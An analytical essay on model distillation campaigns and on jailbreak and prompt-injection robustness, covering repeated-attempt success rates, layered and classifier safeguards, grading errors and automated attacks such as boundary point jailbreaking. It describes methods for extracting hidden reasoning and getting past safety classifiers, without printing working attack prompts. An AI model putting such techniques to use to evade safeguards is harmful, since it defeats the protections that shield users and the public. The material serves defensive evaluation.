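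Repeated tries work differently for a distiller. Someone who needs a single jailbreak can get it eventually even if a safeguard lets only 1% of queries through. A distiller who sends 100 queries to the same system gets one useful answer on average, and may need thousands. What counts is the total:

useful answers = queries × share of queries that produce a useful answer

Cutting either the number of queries or the useful information in each answer by 90% cuts the total a distiller collects by 90%. A defence that stops most extraction, but not all of it, can therefore be worth having against a distiller even if a patient jailbreaker would get past it. But nearly every query on ordinary questions produces a useful answer, so the distiller only has to send enough queries and doesn't need to find a gap in the defence.

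### What $20 bought in 2024

Some attackers try to recover part of the model itself. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, 2024) recovered the entire final layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. This layer turns the model's internal calculations into a score for each possible next word. For under $200, the team also found the exact width of a larger model, gpt-3.5-turbo, which gives a rough idea of its overall size. They estimated that recovering its final layer would cost less than $2,000 in queries. The team had OpenAI's permission and deleted the data afterwards.

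Paying customers could recover the final layer of a commercial model exactly, which was surprising even though nobody could build a rival from that layer alone.

The attack worked on services that returned detailed numerical scores or let customers adjust them. Carlini and colleagues reported it privately, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block it or make it more expensive. Restricting outputs suited this case because the attacker depended on numbers that most customers didn't need. Any disruption was limited to developers who used these features.

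Distillation is harder to stop this way. Carlini and colleagues distinguish between fidelity, where the copy behaves identically to the original on every input, and accuracy, where it does about as well at some task. Their own attack aimed for fidelity. A distiller usually wants only accuracy, for which the model's text output is enough, and a company can't withhold that text because it is what the company sells.

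### 667 exchanges per account

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling its model Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. These figures come only from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accused and used the findings to argue for the chip export controls it already supported.

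| Company | Exchanges | Main targets | Evidence for who was responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading answers, avoiding censored topics | request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | reasoning, tool use, coding, computer vision | metadata that matched senior staff's public profiles |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding and tool use | metadata, infrastructure and the timing of its product plans |

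The campaigns Anthropic reported involved 16 million exchanges across 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or about 667 per account. Anthropic did not say how long the campaigns lasted, but each account would have averaged about 22 exchanges a day over a month, or fewer than seven a day over 100 days. Many honest programmers probably send more. A limit low enough to slow the average fraudulent account would therefore also interrupt ordinary customers, and the distiller could make up the loss by opening more accounts.

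The price of those accounts matters more. Excluding charges for the model's answers, 24,000 accounts would cost $24,000 at $1 each, or 0.15 cents per exchange, and $480,000 at $20 each, or 3 cents per exchange. Halving the exchanges allowed per account would double these costs.

Account use also varied widely. Moonshot used only "hundreds" of accounts. If it used 500, each averaged about 6,800 exchanges, ten times the overall average, so a per-account limit might have slowed that campaign. By contrast, one reseller managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

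Anthropic found the campaigns by comparing activity across accounts. DeepSeek's accounts had synchronized traffic and shared payment methods. A single prompt could look harmless, but Anthropic saw similar prompts arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. IP addresses and reports from other companies helped to identify who ran the campaigns. Distillation requires many queries even when they are spread across accounts, so it leaves much more evidence than splitting one harmful task among three accounts does.

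Detecting a campaign didn't necessarily end it quickly. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Resellers replaced banned accounts with new ones. Anthropic responded with classifiers that look for distillation, tools for spotting coordinated accounts and stricter identity checks. It also began sharing technical clues with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities.

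### How little data can be useful

Some distillers need far fewer than millions of exchanges. According to the Reuters investigation, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model for a November 2024 paper. After translation, they had 10,750 examples, which they used to further train Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. At Anthropic's average of 667 exchanges per account, eight accounts could have supplied 5,000 answers. The team may have collected more answers than it kept, but a project of this size would still be very hard to tell from ordinary use.

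A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that copying was attractive because one expensive query could be used repeatedly. Developers can store a good answer and train several student models on it, so closing the account that obtained it doesn't remove the stored copy. A few thousand examples can teach a model selected skills, but not everything a leading model can do.

Two document reviews that don't depend on the companies whose models were copied found that Chinese developers distil Western models. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. The Jamestown Foundation, a US research organisation, reviewed dozens of academic and industry papers for *Chinese research details distillation for military use*. Published papers can show that the practice is widespread, but they can't confirm Anthropic's account totals or its claims about who ran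 the campaigns.

### The September advisory and the replies

In September 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these companies extracted billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, from American models. They describe distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy and say it was carried out "likely with Chinese government awareness".

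The advisory adds detail to Anthropic's account, but some of it is hard to accept as written. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, although neither came out until later in 2025. Either the dates or the list must be wrong. The list for Moonshot oddly includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download and run. These problems are a reason not to rely on the advisory alone for what a particular company took, though they don't disprove the wider accusation.

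The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reported that a Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development, and that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment. Chinese officials had taken a softer line in private talks in Chengdu in July, according to a US official cited by Reuters. They defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

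The US agencies agree that distillation is a legitimate technique, so defending it as legitimate doesn't address the use of fraudulent accounts. The American companies also face lawsuits from artists, authors and publishers who say the companies trained on their work illegally, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. Hsiao (2026) reported in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that American developers now build products on Chinese models, but those are open models, which their makers offer for others to use.

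Accounts differ on how much distillation explains China's progress. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Kyle Chan similarly argued in testimony to a US House committee that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent and that Chinese researchers have published genuine innovations.

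The number of exchanges doesn't show how much the American models' answers helped the Chinese models. DeepSeek accounted for only about 1% of the exchanges Anthropic reported, yet many people concluded from its R1 model in early 2025 that China was catching up. Anthropic could count only the exchanges it detected on its own service, and some answers help a student model far more than others. A better test would be to train the same student model with and without the American answers, but only the Chinese companies have what they would need to do this with their own models.

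Both sides see a danger in relying on distillation. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued that distilled models' abilities may not hold up over time (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). The Shanghai researchers warned that too much distillation could leave developers waiting for other companies' breakthroughs.

### Hiding the reasoning

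Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is especially good training data for a student model because it shows how to reach the answer as well as the answer itself. AI companies often hide the reasoning or show only a summary, which is response obfuscation applied to successful queries.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a campaign, first seen in early July 2026, to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models. The operators got the models to reveal it through ordinary interactions, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database.

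OpenAI followed this in November with *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which sets out defences ranging from model training to account bans. In OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to O'Shei's *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026). At 0.2%, someone who wanted a single piece of hidden reasoning would still have an 86% chance of getting it within 1,000 independent tries. But a distiller would get an average of two pieces from those tries, down from 540. At the same price per query, each piece would cost 270 times as much.

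That calculation assumes that the distiller keeps using the same attacks. An adaptive distiller would look for an attack that works more often and then use it thousands of times, much as a jailbreaker reuses a universal jailbreak. So a low average in a company's own tests is encouraging, but a single new attack could undo much of the gain.

OpenAI also tested whether exact reasoning is worth protecting by training student models on coding and defensive security tasks. Students that saw the teacher's exact reasoning outperformed those that saw summaries, so providing summaries instead reduces what a distiller gains but doesn't eliminate it. Final answers are useful too. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning in 2024, and the Shanghai team still found its answers worth training on.

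Anthropic reported a similar improvement in October. *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites "early evidence" that new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90% to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that distillers now extracted 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens, an equivalent reduction. If the same cut applied to the 16 million exchanges reported in February, between 160,000 and 1.6 million would remain, and even the lower figure is about the size of DeepSeek's whole campaign. Anthropic can also measure only the distillation it knows about, so if some distillers became harder to detect, the measured amount would fall even though the real amount had not.

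Every customer loses something when a company hides a model's reasoning. O'Shei, a software developer, objects that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need them to check what an AI agent is doing. The reasoning isn't always reliable, but it is often the first sign that an agent has gone wrong, and without it a developer may find out only after the agent has deleted something. A summary of the reasoning may leave out the step that mattered. OpenAI's service also discards hidden reasoning when a user edits an earlier message, so a developer who fixes a prompt may have to pay for the model to work through the problem again.

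### What the other defences cost honest users

Regional limits are easy to evade. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, yet the distillers bought access through resellers. The US agencies describe a grey market of such resellers, known as "transfer stations", and say that the Chinese companies' systems switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one. Honest developers in China must either do without Claude or use the same resellers, so the limits may even help distillers hide among legitimate customers.

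Identity checks make accounts more expensive, which matters when a campaign needs thousands of them. Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and startups because distillers exploited these routes most often. These routes also serve people who may have little money or paperwork, or whose work looks suspicious from outside. A student or a two-person company may give up on a process that a well-funded distiller can pay a reseller to handle.

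Usage limits offer some protection against copying through flat-rate subscriptions because they raise the price per query. The agencies say that Chinese companies save money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers. Suppose a $200 subscription allows 10,000 queries a month. Someone who uses them all pays 2 cents per query, and a limit of 2,000 would raise that to 10 cents. The same limit would also cut the heaviest honest users' queries by four-fifths.

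Linking accounts is better suited to detecting distillation, because distillers can't avoid sending many queries. The agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage and for subscriptions with unusually heavy use. But a startup's account may show the same pattern on the day it launches a product. Researchers testing a model may also send thousands of similar questions about one skill, sometimes from several accounts that share a university's payment details.

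Suppose a service has 10 million honest accounts and 24,000 fraudulent ones, and its detector flags 0.1% of the honest accounts and 90% of the fraudulent ones. It flags 10,000 honest accounts and 21,600 fraudulent ones, so almost a third of the flagged accounts belong to honest users. If the company bans every flagged account, some of those users lose a service their business depends on. A human review or a quick appeal would help them, but it would also give the distillers more time.

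Companies can also share what they find, which helps when a distiller moves from one provider to another. The White House promised in April 2026 to support this, though Lawfare's commentators were "underwhelmed" by the measures it committed to. Sharing also means that a researcher whom one company wrongly flags could lose access to several.

The most troubling recommendation in the September advisory is that companies subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers. The altered answers could worsen a model trained on them, and the distiller would have paid for them. But The Next Web points out that ordinary customers wrongly flagged as distillers would also get worse answers, with no way of knowing it. The agencies say the Chinese companies already check the quality of the data they collect to detect such countermeasures. A small business that uses the answers to write software or advise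 clients is much less likely to check. The agencies recommend that companies tell legitimate researchers about the alterations, but this helps only researchers the company already recognises as legitimate, who are the least likely to be flagged by mistake.

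## Chatbot safeguards after one attempt and after many

A jailbreaker, unlike a distiller, may need only one useful answer and can keep trying until an attempt works. Yet developers have often judged chatbot safeguards by static tests, which allow no retries. When researchers re-tested twelve published defences in October 2025, adaptive attackers got past most of them.

*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) measured how much of an adaptive attacker's success comes from extra tries and how much from reading the replies.

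### One attempt and ten

Bayoumi and colleagues compared defences that work without retraining, using two small models that anyone can download, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. A "self-reminder" adds a note about safety after the user's message. "Spotlighting" marks the message as data and tells the model not to follow instructions in it. The team's layered defence does both, then has the same model review its answer without the user's message. If the model classifies the answer as harmful, the user gets a refusal instead.

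For the static test, the team sent 300 harmful prompts from a public collection called HarmBench, once each. For the adaptive test, they gave the same 300 goals to another small model, Mistral 7B, which wrote its own prompts, read the replies and had up to ten attempts at each goal. A separate classifier judged every reply and counted an attack as successful only if the reply itself was harmful.

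| Defence | Qwen, fixed prompts | Qwen, ten attempts | Llama, fixed prompts | Llama, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

On Qwen, the layered defence stopped about 70% of the attacks that would have worked in the static test, but only about 40% of those that would have worked within ten attempts. On Llama, spotlighting and the self-reminder did equally well in the static test, but spotlighting let through almost twice as many attacks as the self-reminder after ten attempts.

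Even so, success rose less than it would have if every goal were equally easy to reach. With ten independent tries at 9.7% each, an attacker would reach 64% of the goals on Qwen, but the actual figure was 45.0%. On Llama, ten tries at 4.0% each would reach 34%, compared with an actual 11.7%. Some goals are evidently much harder than others, as Schaeffer and colleagues found with commercial models.

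Most of the layered defence's advantage in the static test came from having the model reread its answer. Without that step, the defence would have let through 18.3% of the fixed prompts on Qwen, little better than spotlighting alone. Spotlighting and the self-reminder both depend on the model obeying an added instruction, so they tend to fail together. On Qwen, attackers got past the self-reminder on 73% of the goals where they got past spotlighting. Rereading the answer doesn't have this weakness, but it works only if the model can recognise its own harmful output. The layered defence may have held up so much better on Llama because Llama is better at this.

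The extra protection also blocks more honest users. On 250 harmless prompts worded to resemble harmful ones, the layered defence raised wrong refusals from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama. Ordinary prompts would trigger far fewer. Most of these refusals came from the changes to the input. The rereading step caused about a third of the 49 wrong refusals on Qwen and just four of Llama's 64. A defence that relied more on rereading might therefore keep much of the protection with fewer wrong refusals.

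The team had first tried to spare honest users by applying its defences only to prompts that a classifier flagged as risky. The classifier passed 116 of the 300 harmful prompts as safe, and those 116 accounted for 73% of the successful attacks.

### Trying again without reading the replies

To separate the effect of repetition from that of feedback, Bayoumi and colleagues reran the attack on Qwen for a random sample of 100 goals, with the replies hidden. After each failure, the attacking model learned only that the attempt had failed.

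| Attacker | Goals reached, no defence | Goals reached, layered defence |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts, one try each | 33 | 11 |
| Up to ten tries, replies hidden | 70 | 41 |
| Up to ten tries, replies visible | 72 | 48 |

Retrying without reading the replies added 37 goals on the undefended model and 30 on the defended one. Reading the replies added another 2 and 7, and either of these smaller gains could easily be due to chance. Most of the gain from retrying must have come from later attempts, because Mistral's first attempts scored within 7 percentage points of the fixed prompts across the full tests. Some of it may have come from Mistral's prompts being better than the fixed ones.

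Many individual results also depended on chance. When the team repeated the visible-reply attack with a new random seed, the totals were again 72 and 48, but about a quarter of the goals had a different outcome. An attacker who fails to achieve a goal in ten attempts may well achieve it in the next ten.

Bayoumi and colleagues conclude that making refusals less informative is unlikely to help much. That seems right for these models. Replacing every explained refusal with a bare "no" would inconvenience honest users and stop few attackers, if any. However, the attacker who could not see the replies still had one-bit feedback, because the program reported each failure and stopped at the first success. The experiment therefore shows how much a refusal's wording helps an attacker, but not what would happen if attackers did not know whether they had succeeded. A chatbot can hardly hide success,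 since the attacker is trying to obtain the harmful answer and will see it in the reply.

The conclusion may also not hold for stronger safeguards. Blind repetition worked here because the first attempt already had a fair chance. If a safeguard let through one attempt in 100,000, ten independent attempts would succeed 0.01% of the time, and a thousand only 1%. An attacker with a limited query budget would have to learn from failed attempts, and clues in the refusals about why they failed could save many queries. The classifiers that protect Claude and GPT-5 are closer to this case than a 7-billion-parameter model checking its own answers is.

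The attacker, Mistral 7B, was also weak. It received only its last six attempts and the first 500 characters of each reply, and a more capable model might have made better use of the same text. With 100 goals, the experiment could also have missed a real feedback benefit somewhat larger than 7 points.

Ten attempts took little computing time in this setting, about four minutes per goal on a single consumer graphics card. But the successful prompts rarely worked on another model. Of those that beat a defended Qwen, only 7% also worked when the team tried them once on Llama behind the same defence. An attacker who switches models would usually have to run a new search.

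### Layers that fail on the same requests

Developers often stack several safeguards in the hope that one will catch what another misses. If two layers each let through 10% of attacks and fail independently, together they let through 1%. If their failures are correlated, the share is higher. For a single prompt that both layers see, it is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares each layer lets through and ρ is the correlation between their failures. With a correlation of 0.5, the two 10% layers let through 5.5%, more than five times as much as independent ones.

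Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested a stack of seven safeguard layers on two older small models, using 100 harmful requests. On Vicuna 7B, the main model, their strongest attack succeeded 74% of the time with no safeguards. A safeguard classifier cut this rate to 3%. None of the other six layers brought it below 65%, so Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested those six without the classifier.

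In attacks on the six layers separately, 47% of attempts got past all six, compared with 57% in attacks on the assembled stack. The best single layer let through 65%, so adding the other five reduced the attack success rate by only about 7 points.

The layers failed together mainly because some requests were easy to get answered regardless of the safeguard. These differences in difficulty explained 71% of the correlation between pairs of the six weaker layers. Two separate runs of the same attack on the unprotected model agreed about as closely as any two layers did. Differences in difficulty also make success rates rise more slowly than the repeated-attempt formula predicts, but here they hurt the defender.

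Combining the seven layers produced more false positives than the pair had predicted. When each layer was tested alone, 60% of a set of harmless prompts drew a refusal from at least one layer. The assembled stack refused 83%, and the additional 23 percentage points were prompts that no layer had refused alone. On another set of 400 harmless prompts, designed to provoke wrong refusals, the stack answered two.

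The 3% success rate against the classifier also depended on the kind of attack. That attack tried a median of 720 candidate prompts per request. Another attack tried only 24 and was much weaker against the unprotected model, where it succeeded 22% of the time, but it still succeeded 19% of the time against the classifier. A defender who tested only the larger-budget attack would have overestimated the classifier's protection, because the other attack succeeded about six times as often.

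### Success rates at the same budget

Papers on jailbreaks often report one success rate per attack, at whatever number of attempts the authors chose. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) re-ran 11 published attacks with the same maximum number of calls to the target model. It recorded how many harmful requests each attack had succeeded on after every call, which gives a curve for each attack instead of a single rate.

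Whether TAP or Best-of-N succeeds more often against Llama 3.1 8B depends on the number of attempts. TAP uses another language model to revise its prompts, while Best-of-N keeps sending random variations of the same prompt.

| Calls allowed per request | TAP | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60.5% | 43.5% |
| 100 | 91.5% | 96.0% |

At equal budgets, TAP leads Best-of-N by 17 points after 5 calls and trails it by 4.5 after 100. Feng and colleagues found a similar reversal on GPT-4.1-mini. If one paper reported TAP after 5 calls and another reported Best-of-N after 100, Best-of-N would seem better by 35.5 points, and with the budgets swapped, TAP would seem better by 48.

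The ranking of the attacks also depends on the target. On GPT-4o, TAP still led after 100 calls, at 85.0% to 54.5%. A larger budget doesn't guarantee a better result than one good prompt. A single fixed template succeeded on 62% of requests to Llama at the first call, and Best-of-N still had a lower success rate after ten.

The relevant part of the curve depends on the service. If an operator closes accounts after 20 flagged queries and replacement accounts are expensive, the success rate within 20 calls may be most of what it needs to know. If accounts cost a few cents, the operator should consider success rates at much higher call counts. However, call counts don't show how many queries are flagged, and neither do total query counts for image attacks.

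He and colleagues count calls to the attacker's own model separately from calls to the target. Some attacks need few calls to the target because the attacker does a lot of work beforehand. The operator never sees that work and can't limit it, but the attacker still has to pay for it. A single total for both kinds of call would hide this difference.

### Errors in the grading

Two success rates measured at equal budgets may still differ because different graders judged the replies. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, the automated grader, itself a language model, refused to judge 240 of 8,003 replies, and a second grader classed 167 of those as successful attacks. Counting the grader's refusals as failed attacks would have lowered the main attack's success rates by 7 to 9 percentage points for most safeguards.

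The grader was also inconsistent, changing its verdict 4.7% of the time when it judged the same reply twice. One of the researchers labelled 618 replies without seeing the automated verdicts. Most were chosen because they were hard to judge. The researcher counted 494 successful attacks, compared with 402 for the automated graders. Using the human labels raised the main attack's success rates by up to 6 percentage points, depending on the safeguard.

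Retries make a grader's false positives a bigger problem. Suppose a grader wrongly counts one failed attempt in 100 as a success, and its errors are independent. After ten attempts, it would have recorded a success for 9.6% of the goals the attacker never achieved, and after 100 attempts for 63%. Missed successes matter less as attempts increase, because the grader may recognise a later one.

Bayoumi and colleagues argue that grading errors don't affect their comparisons, since the same classifier judged everything. That is reasonable for comparing safeguards at the same number of attempts, but not for comparing one attempt with ten. At a 1% error rate, the true figure for the layered defence on Qwen would be about 39% instead of 45.0%. That is still four times the 9.7% from the static test, so grading errors of this size would explain only a small part of the increase. Plain refusals are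 also easy to grade, so the real error may be smaller.

### Fifteen commercial models over several turns

An attacker can also use queries to hold a conversation, in which each message builds on the model's earlier replies. In the tests by He and colleagues, every call started a new conversation. In *Proprietary Problems*, a report from the technology company Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) compared single prompts with conversations on 15 commercial models. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts and made a total of 6,986 multi-turn attacks across all the models.

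| Model | One turn | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

Across all the models tested, attack success rates ranged from 2.2% to 64.9% in one turn and from 7.9% to 88.3% over several turns. Single-prompt attacks worked almost equally often on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, but attacks over several turns worked more than twice as often on GPT-5.4. Turning on Grok's reasoning mode halved the success rate of attacks over several turns, so a customer's choice of setting can matter as much as the choice of model.

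All three Amazon models resisted attacks better over several turns than in one. If both tests had started with the same prompts, extra turns could only have increased the share of attacks that eventually succeeded. The tests must therefore have differed in other ways, such as the prompts or the goals, so the gap between the columns doesn't measure the effect of extra turns alone. The results are more useful for showing that a ranking based on single prompts can mislead a buyer.

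Conley and Chang tested the models without the filters and instructions that companies add to finished products, and deliberately included difficult prompts. Attacks on the products would probably succeed less often.

### Prompt injection by number of attempts

In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that a model reads, such as a web page, an email or a file. NIST, the US standards institute, also calls this agent hijacking, because the planted text may make an AI agent act for the attacker instead of its user. The user does nothing wrong and may never see the text.

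Anthropic has published attack success rates at several attempt counts in its system cards, the safety reports it releases with new models. The Decoder reported figures for Claude Opus 4.5 from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. Strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If attempts were independent and every target equally weak, 4.7% would become 38% after ten attempts and over 99% after 100. This estimate is close to the measured rate for ten attempts but far too high for 100, because some targets withstood all 100 attempts.

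An agent's task can matter more than the number of attempts. According to VentureBeat, all 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts. Additional safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

The May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 still gave results at 1, 10 and 100 attempts, according to a later VentureBeat comparison, which found no such results from OpenAI, Google or Meta. Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 used a newer benchmark with up to 15 attempts. TechFeed reported that the newer benchmark covers 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and that it replaced the older one because Claude models had nearly reached the best possible score on it.

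| Model, newer benchmark | One attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |

Schneier, who quotes these results, notes that Muse Spark, the best model from another developer, had a rate of 16.5% within 15 attempts. In September, Anthropic called Claude Mythos 5.1 its most robust model so far on the same benchmark.

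Opus 5's 2.0% within 15 attempts can't be compared with Opus 4.5's 63% within 100, because the newer benchmark uses different attacks and a smaller budget. If repeated attempts on each target are independent, Opus 5's rate within 100 attempts would be between 2.0% and about 13%. The upper figure applies if all targets are equally weak, and an adaptive attacker might exceed it. Opus 4.8 is a better comparison because it was tested on the same benchmark, and Opus 5's rate was almost two-thirds lower.

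OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 gives an average success rate per attack. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports this average as 3.77% for Sol and 2.94% for the best of its sister models when the attacker's instructions arrive in outside content. Sol's average is close to its one-attempt rate on the Gray Swan benchmark, although the tests differ. The average alone does not show whether persistent attackers would reach 4% of their targets or 40%.

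The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded on Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios. If these were a random sample of possible scenarios, the result would still be consistent with attacks succeeding in up to about 2.3% of them.

An attacker who plants instructions on a web page also has different feedback and a different budget from a jailbreaker. The attacker may not see how a stranger's agent responds, but can open an account with the same agent and test the page there first. One page can then reach many agents without further work. If 10,000 agents read it and the instructions work 0.2% of the time, the attacker can expect to hijack about 20 of them, and each user's account would show only one visit to a bad page.

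## Refusals as a signal from the classifiers on Claude and GPT-5

Anthropic and OpenAI protect their leading models with safeguard classifiers that are much harder to get past than the defences Bayoumi and colleagues tested on small models. An attacker still learns from each refusal that the attempt failed. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, showed that a program could get past both companies' classifiers with no other feedback.

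*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's system. One classifier checks the user's prompt, and another checks the model's answer as it appears and can stop it partway. A "constitution" lists in plain language what to permit and what to block. The constitution for chemical weapons, for example, permits explanations of school chemistry but not help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model uses the list to write thousands of examples of each kind, and Anthropic trains both classifiers on them. If a new threat appears, Anthropic can change the list and retrain the classifiers.

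The system is meant to stop people without expertise from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues argue that such a person would need detailed answers to most of their questions, and would have to rely on those answers because they couldn't check the science themselves. A jailbreak that works on one question is much less useful to them than a universal one, so Anthropic's tests looked mainly for universal jailbreaks.

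OpenAI's reasoning is similar. GPT-5 had a classifier that checked users' prompts. The July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 largely keeps GPT-5's assumptions about biological and chemical attackers and describes two stages of monitoring. A fast classifier picks out conversations on sensitive topics, and a slower model reads them and blocks high-risk answers. OpenAI worries less about missing one bad answer because it expects an attacker to need repeated help with problems. Frequent refusals or bans would then create "meaningful friction".

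### Thousands of hours of human testing

Anthropic first tested a prototype through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws. It invited 405 people and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that got detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the paper, 183 people actively took part over two months. Sharma and colleagues estimated from usage logs that the participants spent 4,720 hours on it (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

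Nobody got all ten answers, even at half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Nobody got more than six at a level of detail similar to the unguarded model's. One report looked like a success, but a fault in the setup had let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier flagged an answer. The prototype was also unfit for release because it refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing power.

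An improved version fixed most of this. In a static test with 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks, 86% succeeded against Claude alone and 4.4% against Claude with the new classifiers. Refusals of ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, which could have been chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Computing costs rose by 23.7%.

In February 2025, Anthropic then invited the public to spend a week trying to get a guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two days, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and another had come close. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

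The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone trying to make a weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. On a real service, it could investigate users who kept triggering them and update the classifiers in response.

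### A cheaper second version

Later testing found weaknesses that came from judging the prompt and the answer separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) replaced the two classifiers with one that reads both together. Testers found 2.2 times fewer serious vulnerabilities per attempt, but the new classifier needed 50% more computing power.

Anthropic more than made up for that by adding a probe as a first stage. The probe uses little computing time and screens every exchange by reading the model's internal calculations, then passes suspicious ones on for a closer look. A false alarm at this stage uses some extra computing time but doesn't cause a refusal.

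| | 2025 system | January 2026 system |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| Added computing cost | 23.7% | about 1% |
| Human testing | 3,700 hours (public demonstration) | 1,700 hours |
| Attempts | over 300,000 chats | 198,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks found | 1 | 0 |

The conference version of *Constitutional Classifiers++* also describes a two-stage system without the probe. It withstood more than 560,000 test queries and refused only 0.036% of ordinary traffic. It used 5.4 times less compute than the single large classifier, while the system with the probe used 40 times less.

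Anthropic counted one serious vulnerability in the 198,000 attempts on the January system. One event is too few to give a precise rate, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 36,000 to one in 8 million. At the observed rate, an attacker making independent attempts would need about 137,000 for a 50% chance of finding a vulnerability. The testers averaged 116 attempts an hour, so one person working at their pace would need almost 1,200 hours, though a program could do it much faster.

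### An automated search for $330

AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, published in February 2026, describes an automated search that received only one-bit feedback. The search found universal jailbreaks for both Constitutional Classifiers and GPT-5's input classifier. These jailbreaks worked on biological misuse questions that the search had not used. Anthropic confirmed that it knew of no earlier fully automated attack that had succeeded against its system with so little information. OpenAI confirmed that it knew of no earlier automated attack on its classifier that hadn't started from an attack devised by a person.

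| | Constitutional Classifiers | GPT-5's input classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 660,000 | 800,000 |
| Cost of queries | $330 | $210 |
| Cost per thousand queries | $0.50 | $0.26 |
| Average score | 25.5% | 75.6% |
| Best score in 50 tries per question | 39.9% | 94.3% |

The scores measure how many specific technical details the answers contained, so 25.5% doesn't mean that a quarter of the questions got a full answer. With some basic extra prompting, the scores against Anthropic's system rose to 68% on average, from zero before the search, and to 80.4% for the best of 50.

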